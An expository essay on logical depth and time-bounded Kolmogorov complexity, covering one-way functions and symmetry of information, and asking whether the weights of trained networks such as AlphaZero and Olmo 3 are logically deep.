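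A deep string can also be easy to trace back. Suppose we replace the hash function in the chain with a scrambling function that runs backward as easily as forward, such as a cipher with a published key, and print a block every 2.5 × 10^8 steps as before. If the function has no shortcut, the string still takes 28 hours to make. But an observer can recover the seed in about 25 seconds, because it is only 2.5 × 10^8 backward steps from the first printed block.

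### Lost bits and hidden bits

An observer who has the object x and can afford t steps needs K^t(h|x) bits of help to produce the history h. These are the lost bits plus the hidden bits:

K^t(h|x) = K(h|x) + (K^t(h|x) − K(h|x))

As t grows, the hidden part shrinks to zero and the lost part stays as it is.

The equation is trivial, and "lost" and "hidden" are not standard terms, but the hidden part has an established definition. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) defines the computational depth of a string x given a string y as K^t(x|y) − K(x|y). Hidden information is therefore the depth of the history given the object, and the computation needed to make the object corresponds to the depth of the object given the history. For the string made from 1,000 seeds, the depth of the string given the seeds is about zero, and the depth of the seeds given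 the string is about 128,000 bits.

A slow growth law limits how much depth a fast computation can add. Antunes and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time function turns h into x, the depth of x exceeds that of h by at most a term of order log n, where the time limits for the two depths differ polynomially. They assume that there are very strong pseudorandom generators that can stretch a seed of order log n bits into n bits. Some such assumption is necessary, because if randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem solvable in exponential time, a fast function could treat its random input as coin tosses and compute a deep string from it. The depth of h given x has no comparable limit and can be nearly as large as the length of h.

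By the chain rule, K(h) + K(x|h) equals K(x) + K(h|x) up to a logarithmic term. If a short program turns the history h into the object x, then K(x|h) is small, so the lost information, K(h|x), is roughly K(h) − K(x), however long the process ran.

Suppose someone hashes 1,000 coin tosses into 256 bits. The complexity falls from about 1,000 bits to about 256, so about 744 bits are lost. With unlimited time, an observer could list all the 1,000-bit strings that have this hash, about 2^744 of them, but the hash would give her no reason to prefer one over another. With ordinary computing power she can't find even one, so she needs about 1,000 bits of help to recover the tosses. About 744 of these are the lost bits, and the other 256 are hidden, meaning she could get them from the hash if she had unlimited time.

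The table below gives the same accounting for several objects, leaving out logarithmic terms and the fixed lengths of programs. It assumes that the observer has the code of the generator or hash function. The limit t is any amount of computing that people could carry out.

| Object x | History h | Time to make x from a concise description | Lost bits | Hidden bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
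| Record of a million coin tosses | The tosses | Milliseconds | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 pseudorandom blocks | The 1,000 seeds | Milliseconds | 0 | 128,000 |
| String sampled from the hash chain | The 128-bit seed | 28 hours | 0 | 128 |
| Slowly computed table with its program attached | The program | Over 2^10000 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Disk of zeros that once held a million coin tosses | The tosses | Milliseconds | 1,000,000 | 0 |
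| 256-bit hash of 1,000 coin tosses | The tosses | Microseconds | 744 | 256 |

The nonzero entries in the last column and the figure of 28 hours depend on the generator and the hash function being secure, which has not been proven.

The string x consists of a slowly computed table, the 10,000-bit string from Bennett's search for a provably deep object, followed by the search program. Since one can quickly extract the table from x, the slow growth law implies that x is about as deep as the table. Yet the history of x is easy to read. An observer can copy out the program instantly, though she has no practical way to confirm that it made the table, because she would have to run it.

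The disk of zeros has a counterpart in physics. In a typical system at thermal equilibrium with short-range interactions, the most stable phase forms somewhere, grows, and replaces the others. Bennett says that such systems "forget their initial conditions". Error correction also loses information, because it sends many faulty states to the same corrected state, which contains no record of which fault occurred.

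The answer also depends on which history one asks for. Suppose that for the sampled hash chain, h is a transcript of all 10^12 intermediate states, about 32 terabytes, instead of the seed. An observer with 28 hours can start from the first printed block and recompute all but the first 1/4000 of the transcript. She can't recover the states before that block without the 128-bit seed. Anyone who has a concise description can recover the full transcript by rerunning it, and the depth of x is a lower bound on how long that takes. But she has to find the description first, and depth does not measure how hard it is to find.

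### From bits of help to search time

Each hidden bit halves the chance of a lucky guess. *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) uses a precise version of this for pK^t, the probabilistic complexity in which programs can read shared random bits. If pK^t(h|x) is at most k, then a single universal randomised algorithm, given x, prints h in polynomial time with probability at least about 1/(n · 2^k), where n is the length of the strings.

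The number of hidden bits at one value of t doesn't determine how much more time would be enough to recover them. At any feasible t, the 1,000 seeds amount to 128,000 hidden bits, so a fast algorithm has a chance of about 2^(−128,000) of guessing them all at once. But a search can take far less computation than these odds suggest. An observer who could try all 2^128 possible seeds, comparing each output with the 1,000 blocks, would find every seed in a single pass. Once t is large enough for that pass, the hidden information falls to zero.

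### One-way functions

Whether a quickly made object can have a hidden history depends on whether one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but no randomised polynomial-time algorithm given f(h) for a random h has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output. The inverting algorithm doesn't have to find h itself, because when several inputs share an output, the output doesn't determine which one was used.

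Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list candidate one-way functions based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. A quantum computer could break the classic candidates based on factoring and discrete logarithms. No one has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would imply that P is not equal to NP. Pseudorandom generators, private-key encryption and digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do.

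Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard" to compute on average. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial p, every randomised polynomial-time algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, for any constant ε > 0. Because most strings are incompressible, an algorithm that always answers n is within d log n bits of the right value for all but a fraction 1/n^d of strings. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better.

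If K^t is hard to compute, then a one-way function exists, because anyone who could invert every efficiently computable function could also compute K^t. Let f take a number ℓ and a string of n + c bits, run the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and output ℓ together with whatever the program prints. The constant c is large enough that every n-bit string has a print program of at most n + c bits. To compute K^t(z) for an n-bit string z, they can try to invert f on (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first success gives a shortest program that prints z within t steps, and the length of that program is K^t(z).

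This inverter is reliable only on outputs that f typically produces, and z is a string of coin tosses. But z has a fast program of at most n + c bits, so f produces z, paired with the right length, with probability at least 1/((n + c) · 2^(n+c)). This bound is only a factor of order n smaller than 2^(−n), the probability that coin tossing produces z. An inverter that failed on a substantial share of random strings would therefore also fail on a noticeable share of f's outputs.

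Conversely, suppose that one-way functions exist. Then pseudorandom generators exist too. Their outputs have a small K^t, because the seed and the generator's code are enough to print them quickly. Strings of coin tosses almost always have a large K^t. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

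An algorithm that is wrong on a few strings is harder to rule out, because pseudorandom strings are so rare that all its errors could fall on them. Liu and Pass solve this by building a generator that lengthens its seed by only order log n bits and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are spread over so many strings that an algorithm with few errors must be right on a good share of them.

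The same proof covers printing a shortest fast program, not just giving its length, so the two tasks are equally feasible or infeasible on average over random strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) offers a natural interpretation of the theorem, that efficient procedures cannot reliably recover the length of a string's shortest fast description from the string alone. The theorem concerns uniformly random strings and a small fraction of errors, so it does not show that the description of any particular object is hard to find.

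### How time limits break the symmetry of information

By the chain rule, x contains as much information about y as y does about x. That is, K(y) − K(y|x) equals K(x) − K(x|y), up to a logarithmic term. According to Levin, Kolmogorov suggested in the 1960s that people study whether this symmetry of information holds under time limits.

If one-way functions exist, symmetry of information fails for programs that must run in polynomial time. Let f be one-way and one-to-one, let h be a random n-bit string and let x = f(h). A fast program of about n bits can print the pair (h, x) by storing h and computing x. Describing x alone also takes about n bits, because x has as many possible values as h. Symmetry would therefore leave only order log n bits for describing h given x. There are only polynomially many programs that short, so one could try them all, check each output by applying f, and invert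 f in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

Longpré and Mocas, and Longpré and Watanabe, made this argument rigorous in the 1990s. Longpré and Watanabe showed that if symmetry holds with an error of e(n) bits, one can invert any candidate one-way function in about 2^(O(e(n))) steps, times a polynomial. A function that resists only polynomial-time attacks therefore guarantees that the hidden information exceeds every fixed multiple of log n. Guaranteeing a number of hidden bits proportional to n requires a function that resists exponential-time attacks.

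Hirahara and colleagues proved the converse in 2023, so one-way functions exist if and only if some polynomial-time process produces pairs (h, x) for which symmetry of information for pK^t fails with noticeable probability. We can think of such a process as tossing coins, recording its history h and leaving behind an object x.

A related theorem in the same paper deals directly with hidden information. It uses rK^t(x), the length of the shortest randomised program that prints x within t steps with probability at least 2/3. Suppose every efficient function can be inverted in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n. Then for every such process and almost all of its runs, rK^t(h|x) exceeds K(h|x) by at most a polynomial in log n bits, for some quasi-polynomial t. In *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima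 (2024) replaced the quasi-polynomial time bounds with polynomial ones. They show that if there are no one-way functions, rK^t and pK^t for polynomial t are both approximately equal to K on average. Without one-way functions, then, the past of an object made by a fast process would almost always be either lost or recoverable in a reasonable time.

The proof for pK^t separates lost from hidden information. Suppose that one can invert every efficient function, and that given x there are about 2^a equally likely histories, so that a bits are lost. Choose a random hash function H and write down H(h), a fingerprint of the true history h that is slightly longer than a bits. Another plausible history is unlikely to have the same fingerprint. The function that runs the process and outputs x, H and H(h) is efficient, so one can invert it to get a history that fits both x and the fingerprint.

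The inverter might return a very implausible history with the same fingerprint. To prevent this, Hirahara and colleagues construct an algorithm that estimates the probability of a history given x and never overestimates it. They make the function reject histories with low estimates. The fingerprint then supplies the lost bits, and the inverter finds the rest.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues write in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) that there is strong evidence that symmetry of information fails for polynomial-time measures, but that a proof would settle long-standing open problems. For Levin's measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, Ronneburger proved unconditionally in 2004 that symmetry fails. A more recent paper proves the same for the randomised version.

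These proofs show that symmetry fails for some pairs of strings, but there may be no fast process that produces those pairs often. Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira, in *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity*, study a related measure in which programs can read shared random bits. No one has shown that, for this measure, a failure of symmetry for some pairs implies a failure on average. A proof would let researchers base one-way functions on a worst-case assumption about problems solvable in randomised exponential time.

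Goldberg and colleagues also consider programs that can guess. Such a program describes a string if at least one sequence of guesses leads it to print that string and every other sequence leads it either to print the same string or to give up. If f is one-to-one, "guess h, check that f(h) = x, and print h" is a very short description of h given x. A one-way function f therefore hides h only from someone who has to search for it, because a correct guess is quick to check. For versions of this description length that also use randomness, symmetry of information holds on average, with no unproven assumptions. In the worst case, symmetry probably fails even for guessing programs, because otherwise the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

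### Searching for a history that fits

Suppose we can quickly check a proposed history against the object x, for instance by rerunning a known process and comparing the result with x. We can then write the check as a Boolean formula φ, and any assignment of true or false to its variables that makes φ true encodes a history that fits x. Finding such a satisfying assignment is hard in general, but Antunes and colleagues prove that it is easy if at least one has low depth given φ. If that depth is d bits at time limit t, a randomised algorithm finds a satisfying assignment in time exponential in d and polynomial in t and n.

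For the proof, let w be the assignment with low depth. Write m for K(w|φ), so that K^t(w|φ) is m + d.

1. Let A be the set of all satisfying assignments that some program of at most m + d bits prints within t steps when it is given φ. The assignment w is one of them.
2. A program with unlimited time can list A and pick out w by its position. So m is at most log₂|A| plus a small term, and A must have about 2^m members or more.
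3. Choose a program of at most m + d bits at random and run it on φ for t steps. There are about 2^(m+d) such programs, and at least 2^m of them print different members of A, so the chance of success is about 2^(−d).
4. Repeat until an output satisfies φ. This takes about 2^d attempts, times a polynomial factor because m + d is unknown and has to be guessed.

For the hash of 1,000 coin tosses, m is 744 and K^t is about 1,000, so d is 256. The set A contains about 2^744 strings, so a random 1,000-bit string is in it with probability 2^(−256). Finding one by brute force therefore takes about 2^256 tries, the usual figure for inverting a 256-bit hash.

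The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it does not give a practical method. The instructions for listing A in step 2 have a fixed length, and each bit of that length doubles the number of attempts. This slowdown counts as a constant factor in complexity theory, but if the instructions take 100 bits, the search takes about 10^30 times as long.

The algorithm finds a history that fits, which need not be the one that happened. If only one history fits, it is the true one, but if 2^744 fit, the one found is almost certainly not, and the searcher has no way to tell. The lost information m cancels out of the success probability, so it doesn't slow the search for a fitting history, but it does prevent the searcher from identifying the true one. The true history doesn't need to have low depth, since any fitting history with low depth will do. Conversely, if x came from a one-way function,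 then for typical x every fitting history must have a lot of hidden information, because otherwise the algorithm would invert the function.

An earlier theorem in *Computational Depth* required a sizable share of the satisfying assignments to have low distinguishing depth, and its algorithm took quasi-polynomial time. Distinguishing depth is the gap between how hard a string is to print and how hard it is to recognise. With basic depth, only one satisfying assignment needs to have low depth.

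Antunes and colleagues show that the converse also holds if strong pseudorandom generators exist: if a randomised algorithm quickly finds a satisfying assignment, then there is one of low depth. Replacing the algorithm's coin tosses with the generator's output on a seed of order log n bits gives a short description that quickly produces an assignment.

Without such generators, the converse can fail. Suppose randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem solvable in exponential time, which hardly anyone believes but nobody has disproved. Under a slightly stronger version of this assumption, some formulas have a single satisfying assignment that a randomised algorithm finds quickly but no short deterministic program prints quickly. The problem comes from measuring hidden information with K^t, which counts random bits towards the program's length. With pK^t, which doesn't count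 them, an assignment that a randomised algorithm reliably finds has almost no hidden information by definition.

### Going back one stage at a time

An investigator might try to recover an intermediate state first and work back from there. Let z be the final object, x an intermediate state and y an early part of the history. If strong pseudorandom generators exist, Antunes and colleagues show that the hidden information about y given z is at most the hidden information about x given z, plus the hidden information about y given both x and z, plus a term of order log n. So if 10 bits of the intermediate state are hidden given the final object, and 20 bits of the early history are hidden given both later stages, then at most about 30 bits of the early history, plus a logarithmic term, are hidden given the final object alone. The time limit for recovering y directly from z has to be polynomially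 larger than the limits for the two separate steps, so the bound gets weak after many stages.

The investigator has to keep z while she works on y. Bennett's XOR of a random string r with a deep string s shows that relative shallowness is not transitive. A string of zeros is shallow given r, and the XOR is shallow given the zeros, but the XOR is deep given r. The inequality is consistent with this example because its last step allows the use of both r and the zeros, and the XOR is still deep given both.

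## Whether trained weights are logically deep

The weights of a trained neural network, written out in a fixed order, form a bit string w. Training may have taken months on thousands of chips. If w is logically deep, w itself is evidence that a computation of roughly that size took place. If w is shallow, a quick process accounts for it just as well, however much computation the training used.

An argument that w is deep needs a description of w that is short and slow. The obvious one is a program that repeats the training. It has to contain the training code, the data in compressed form, the random seed and a record of anything else that affected the result. This gives an upper bound:

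K(w) ≤ code + K(data) + seed + hardware noise + c

The noise comes mostly from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c). When many processors add up their contributions in whatever order they arrive, the sum changes slightly from run to run. Training can amplify these changes until two runs with the same seed end with quite different weights. Developers can make the noise term zero by forcing a fixed order, though this usually slows training somewhat.

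The length of the print program for w is about the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. If the retraining program is g bits shorter, w may be deep at significance levels up to about g. If it is longer, any significance level that admits the retraining program also admits the print program, so the retraining program's running time has no bearing on the depth of w.

### A network that adds modulo 97

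In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97, following a 2021 OpenAI experiment. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. One line of code generates all 9,409 such questions with their answers. The network made no errors on its training questions after the first few epochs (passes through the training data), but its loss on questions it had not seen reached zero only after about 1,000 epochs, a delay that researchers call grokking.

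The network in the 2021 experiment had about 400,000 parameters, so a program that prints them at 32 bits each is about 12.8 million bits long. A program that defines the network, generates the questions and runs the training might take 100,000 bits, including its own arithmetic routines. The seed adds 32 bits, and training on a single processor in a fixed order adds no noise. So K(w) is at most about 1% of the length of the print program.

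By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a unit of text such as a word or symbol). If each question has four tokens and the network sees half of the questions in each of 10,000 epochs, training takes about 5 × 10^14 operations. Copying out w takes about 10^7 operations. If there is no shortcut, w is about 5 × 10^14 steps deep. The final state is 12.8 million bits long, so the significance could run to millions of bits, compared with 108 bits for the final state of the 28-hour hash chain.

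### A chess player that learned from its own games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. Its data term is the rules of chess, a few thousand bits, and a million bits should be plenty for the code. The network has about 23 million parameters, or 740 million bits at 32 bits each. On these figures, the retraining program is about 700 times shorter than the print program.

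The noise could cancel most of that advantage. DeepMind reported that 5,000 chips generated 44 million games in nine hours while other chips updated the network 700,000 times. Timing determined which version of the network played each game and which updates could use that game. Writing down an arbitrary order of arrival for 44 million games takes about a billion bits, more than the weights take. The real order was not arbitrary, but if each game could have changed places with a few thousand others in progress at the same time, recording the order still takes roughly 12 bits per game, or 500 million bits in total.

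DeepMind could presumably have run the same system in lockstep, with every game assigned to a fixed update, and got an equally strong player. The bit count would then be evidence that the weights are deep, whereas for the actual weights it may be nearly inconclusive. In either case, training takes at most about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, based on the rated speed of the chips that played the games.

### A language model with a public corpus

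*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the weights along with the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, and its main training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens. It took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the model's reasoning version.

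At 16 bits per parameter, the print program for this model is about 5.1 × 10^11 bits long, or 64 gigabytes. The corpus, at about four bytes per token, is 22 terabytes. Even if a very good compressor reduced it to 3 bits per token, which is roughly what strong language models achieve, it would take about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, some 32 times as many as the weights.

Retraining would be the shorter description only if the corpus compressed to less than 0.1 bits per token. Nobody can prove a lower bound on K that would rule this out, but the names, dates and prices in the corpus alone make it very hard to believe. As far as anyone knows, the print program is shorter, so the 56 days of training don't show that the weights are deep.

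The break-even point depends only on the ratio of tokens to parameters. A recipe that *Chinchilla* made popular, and that *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes as its unit, uses 20 tokens per parameter. With 16-bit weights, a program that retrains the model is then shorter than one that stores the weights if the text compresses to less than 0.8 bits per token. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), developers now often use ten times as many tokens or more, which lowers the threshold to 0.08 bits or less. Training longer on fresh text makes the retraining program longer and weakens the case for depth.

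If a model with 7 billion parameters writes the whole training corpus, using a pseudorandom generator for its choices, the corpus can be described in about 1.1 × 10^11 bits, however long the text is. A program that retrains a 32-billion-parameter model on this corpus would then be much shorter than one that stores the model's weights and prints them.

| Weights | Bits to print | Bits to retrain | Operations to retrain |
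| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition modulo 97 | 1.3 × 10^7 | about 10^5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 7 × 10^8 | 10^6 if the run repeats exactly, perhaps 5 × 10^8 if not | up to 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5 × 10^11 | about 1.6 × 10^13 | 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B, given the corpus | 5 × 10^11 | about 10^8, plus noise | 10^24 |

### Weights and corpus together

The last row of the table concerns conditional depth. Someone who already has the corpus needs only the code, the seed and the noise to reproduce w. Even if the whole software stack takes 10^8 bits, it is thousands of times shorter than the print program. So, given the corpus, w may be about 10^24 steps deep at a significance of up to 5 × 10^11 bits.

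This works only if the noise stays small. With 10^24 operations and 5 × 10^11 bits to spare, the record of unpredictable events can't exceed an average of one bit per 2 × 10^12 operations. The real run had crashes and restarts, and at one stage its developers trained two versions in parallel and merged them. The developers' decisions take few bits to record. Variations in rounding across 1,024 GPUs could take many more, unless the software fixed the order of the additions.

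By the chain rule, K(w) + K(corpus|w) is about equal to K(corpus) + K(w|corpus). When there is little noise, K(w|corpus) is small, so nearly all the information in w must be information about the corpus. The pair therefore resembles Bennett's XOR example, in which two strings are each shallow but are deep together. The weights on their own may have no description much shorter than themselves, and the corpus is ordinary text, but a program that prints both must either store 64 gigabytes more than necessary or do something like the training.

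The same equation limits how much the weights determine about the corpus. If K(corpus) is 1.6 × 10^13 bits and w has at most 5.1 × 10^11 bits, then w leaves about 97% of the information in the corpus undetermined.

### Why nobody has proved that any weights are deep

To prove that trained weights w are logically deep, one would have to show that no program within b bits of K(w) in length produces them faster than training does. Nobody knows how to prove this, or the equivalent for the digits of pi, so a claim of depth has to assume that there is no shortcut. The claim that a hash chain is deep also assumes this, but cryptographers design hash functions to resist shortcuts, and nobody designs training to do so.

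For very simple networks, a shortcut exists. Training usually means gradient descent, in which each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the network is one linear layer, the error is squared and every step uses all the data, each step multiplies the distance from the best weights w* by the same matrix M. After k steps, the weights are

w_k = w* + M^k (w_0 − w*)

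Repeated squaring gives M^k, so computing the result of a million training steps takes about 20 matrix squarings and a few more multiplications. This result agrees with real training only up to rounding, and the last digits of w might still depend on every step. No comparable formula is known for networks with several layers, but that is not evidence that none exists.

Some ways of obtaining weights also guarantee that the weights are shallow. Piepenbrock (2020) describes an experiment that searched directly for programs that print a network's weights. In round i, the search runs each program of length l for 2^(i−l) steps, so short programs get more time. Any weights it finds have a short and reasonably fast program that prints them. The network in that experiment was a single linear layer, and the search would be infeasible for a large model because each extra bit of program length doubles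 the search time.

Even with no shortcut, the depth of trained weights would be modest by Bennett's standards. Training a model with P parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 20 × P² operations. The weights have N = 16P bits, so this is roughly N²/2. The figure is about 4N² for Olmo 3 32B and about 3N² for the modular network, whereas the provably deep strings take exponential time. Bennett's depth is independent of the machine only up to a polynomial, and a one-tape Turing machine can need about n² steps for something a two-tape machine does in about n. The difference between N² steps of training and N steps of printing is therefore meaningful only if one fixes the machine in advance.

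### Faster recipes and distillation

There is plenty of evidence that training runs waste computation. Ettinger and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B performs nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs, have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

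The speedruns measure performance, and a faster recipe produces different weights. They therefore provide very little evidence about whether a particular w is shallower than its training time suggests, since showing that would require a shortcut that reproduces w bit for bit. They do undermine any claim that a certain level of ability requires a certain amount of training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one network on the outputs of another, often takes much less computation than training from scratch. DeepSeek made a 32-billion-parameter model this way by training a version of Qwen 2.5 32B on the outputs of its larger model R1. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the distilled model scores 70.3 on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 15.7 for Qwen 2.5 32B itself. But distillation requires the teacher or its outputs, so a description of the distilled network has to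 include them or a way to produce them. By the slow growth law, a quick copy of a deep network can also be deep, so distillation does not show that the teacher had a short description from which it could be computed quickly.

### How far weights compress

Any quick way to compress w shortens the fast programs for it and reduces the significance at which w could be deep. Lossless methods give modest savings. DFloat11, a 2025 format, gives common exponents shorter codes and stores 16-bit weights in about 11 bits each. This shortens the print program for Olmo 3 32B to about 3.5 × 10^11 bits and adds little running time.

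Some researchers have tried to estimate K(w) more directly. They run many tiny Turing machines and count how often the machines output each small block of bits. By the coding theorem, a block that appears often has low complexity. With two symbols and five states there are already about 2.7 × 10^13 machines, so the tables stop at blocks of 4 × 4 bits. To score a larger object, they cut it into blocks and sum, over the distinct blocks, each block's estimated complexity plus the logarithm of the number of times it occurs.

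Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, applied this method to networks whose weights take only two values. They trained 200 networks for each architecture, and the estimate generally followed the training loss more closely than did entropy, a purely statistical measure of how varied the blocks are. The networks had to be tiny because there are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks. Once an object is large enough to contain most of them, only the repeat counts can change and the estimate behaves like entropy. For the first version of the study, *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025), they shrank images of handwritten digits to 10 × 10 pixels to avoid this limit.

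Bakhtiarifard and colleagues extended the method to ordinary networks by rounding the weights to 8 bits and scoring each of the eight bit positions separately. For the largest of four small image classifiers, training on more data reduced the estimate to about 5% of its starting value. In the modular arithmetic run, the estimate stayed high while the network failed on unseen questions and fell once the network succeeded. Across 100 trained image models, only the leading bits showed any reduction, and the trailing bits looked random. This is consistent with five of the models keeping most of their accuracy when their weights were rounded to between 4 and 6 bits. Part of the effect may occur because the rounding scale stretches to fit a few unusually large weights, which gives most of the others the same leading bits.

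These estimates are far above K(w), though. They treat the starting weights as incompressible, but a pseudorandom generator produced those weights from a short seed, so their complexity is tiny. In the modular case it stays tiny throughout training. The retraining program prints the weights after k steps if k is written into it, so K never exceeds about 100,000 bits plus log k. The estimates detect patterns that a quick inspection of small blocks can reveal, so they are more like K^t for a small t. They are still useful for judging depth, because they concern the fast programs. Even if such patterns cut the print program for the modular network to a tenth of its length, that program would still be more than ten times as long as the retraining program.

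Another kind of estimate goes in the opposite direction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures the chance that random weights fall into the region around a trained network where networks behave much as it does. The negative logarithm of that chance, in bits, rises while a language model trains. It is also higher for networks that have overfitted, meaning they fit their training data but do badly on new data.

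The two results are compatible because one measures patterns in the digits of w, while the other measures the number of bits needed to single out the network's behaviour among those of random networks. Neither measures the number of computation steps, so neither can show that the weights are logically deep.

### Timing a decompressor

In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) tried to measure computational steps. They compressed 56 black-and-white pictures of 600 × 600 pixels as tightly as they could in the PNG format, and used each one's decompression time as an estimate of its logical depth. They averaged at least 30 runs, cleared the memory between them and switched off background processes.

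The ranking agreed with intuition, with microprocessors, faces, cities and fractals at the top and random-looking pictures near the plain ones at the bottom. It did not correlate significantly with compressed size, which puts random pictures first. The differences in time were small, however. The slowest picture took 2.46 times as long as the fastest, while the largest compressed file was 159.8 times the size of the smallest. The timings reliably separated the pictures into eight groups.

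Zenil and colleagues used Bennett's first definition of logical depth, the running time of the shortest program, which Bennett dropped as too fragile. They suggest testing whether a few extra bits would shorten the decompression times. They wrongly describe the decompression time as a lower bound on logical depth. A compressed file is one program for the picture, and a shorter program may be faster or slower. If the file is within b bits of K, the length of the shortest program, its running time is an upper bound on the depth at significance level b. Otherwise it gives no bound.

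A more basic limit is that PNG decompression is quick by design, since it only copies earlier stretches of the data and undoes simple predictions. A picture whose pixels were the digits of pi from the 10^15th place would decompress like noise. Later work has still used the method. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) recommends it because the first definition is simple and does not require choosing a significance level.

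A test based on decompression time could not detect training in a language model's weights. Decompressing 64 gigabytes takes perhaps 10^12 steps, whether the file contains random numbers or the weights of a model that took 10^24 steps to train.

### The weights and the function they compute

Many different strings w give the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's answers unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, so about 3,900 bits of w can record only which ordering training happened to produce. Changing the seed changes all the weights, and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* treats the resulting differences in loss as noise to average over.

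Since a short program can run a network on a list of questions and print its answers, the slow growth law implies that if the answers are deep, the weights w are deep too. The reverse does not hold. The modular network's complete list of 9,409 answers is shallow, since a loop of a few hundred bits prints it almost instantly. If its weights are deep, the depth lies in incidental details, such as which neuron does which job and the last digits of the weights.

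Nobody knows a short and fast program that gives the same answers as AlphaZero or Olmo 3. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) compares weights to advice in complexity theory, which is extra information that a fast algorithm is given and doesn't have to compute. Training takes months and a single answer takes seconds or minutes, so the weights spare the user from repeating the training. The weights would be logically deep if the retraining program were their shortest description. For a model like Olmo 3, however, the weights also stand in for the training data, which a retraining program would have to include, making it longer than the weights.

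Shorter programs may be enough if the answers only have to be good, not identical. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. When the program can read a trained model's weights without counting them toward its length, 151 kilobytes are enough for strong results on some of the paper's tasks. For models that had gone through only the main phase of training, the programs needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. The later phases of training cut this length by several orders of magnitude.

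The definition sets no time limit, but the tested programs all had to finish in a practical amount of time, so their lengths are upper bounds on the length of the shortest fast program. No one knows in general how short a program could be with unlimited time and no access to the weights, but a chess program could be very short because it could search every line of play to the end.

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves a theorem linking weights to K that also leaves out running time. For networks that can apply the same layers repeatedly without limit, the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function f is about K(f)/log₂ K(f), up to a constant factor. Training may not find these weights, and the network that uses them may be impractically slow because it can loop for any length of time.

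### Jukić's argument

In *Logical Depth as a Framework for Understanding Neural Networks*, Jukić (2026) argues that networks inherit the logical depth of the text and environments they are trained on. He adds that there is "no way of cheating logical depth", so fully interpreting a network would take at least as much computation as training it. He presents this as a loose mental model and says it is not rigorous. Both claims are still worth checking because many people would find them natural.

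His paraphrase of the slow growth law is correct: if an output is deep, then either the input was deep or the computation was long. Inheritance needs the converse, that a deep input makes the output deep, which the law doesn't imply. For example, training with a learning rate of zero returns the starting weights whatever the data. A theorem of Fortnow's provides a less artificial example. Suppose the training data are outputs of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, each from a fresh seed. Any quickly computable model that fits them at least as well as uniform guessing, and never gives any output an extremely small probability, must itself be close to uniform guessing. If the generator runs a 28-hour hash chain on every seed, and the hash has no shortcut, then each output is deep, but the model still learns only to guess uniformly, which is shallow.

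The weights w do inherit the depth of any string the network can quickly reproduce. Suppose a network has memorised the million-bit string sampled from the hash chain and outputs it after a short prompt. The prompt and the code that runs the network form a program that computes the string from w. If this program takes 100,000 bits, and the string is 5 × 10^11 hash applications deep at a significance of 500,000 bits, then w is nearly that deep at a significance of about 400,000 bits.

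For ordinary text and pictures, one would also have to know that the data are deep. Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, conjecture that most data about our world are deep, even for computers that work in parallel. One of their examples is a caption about a sad-looking cat on a keyboard, which takes some thought to visualise but doesn't determine the pixels of the photograph. Their example of an embryo developing from its DNA is more convincing, though months of gestation don't prove that no shorter computation gives the same result. They themselves point out that a long sequential process can end in a shallow state.

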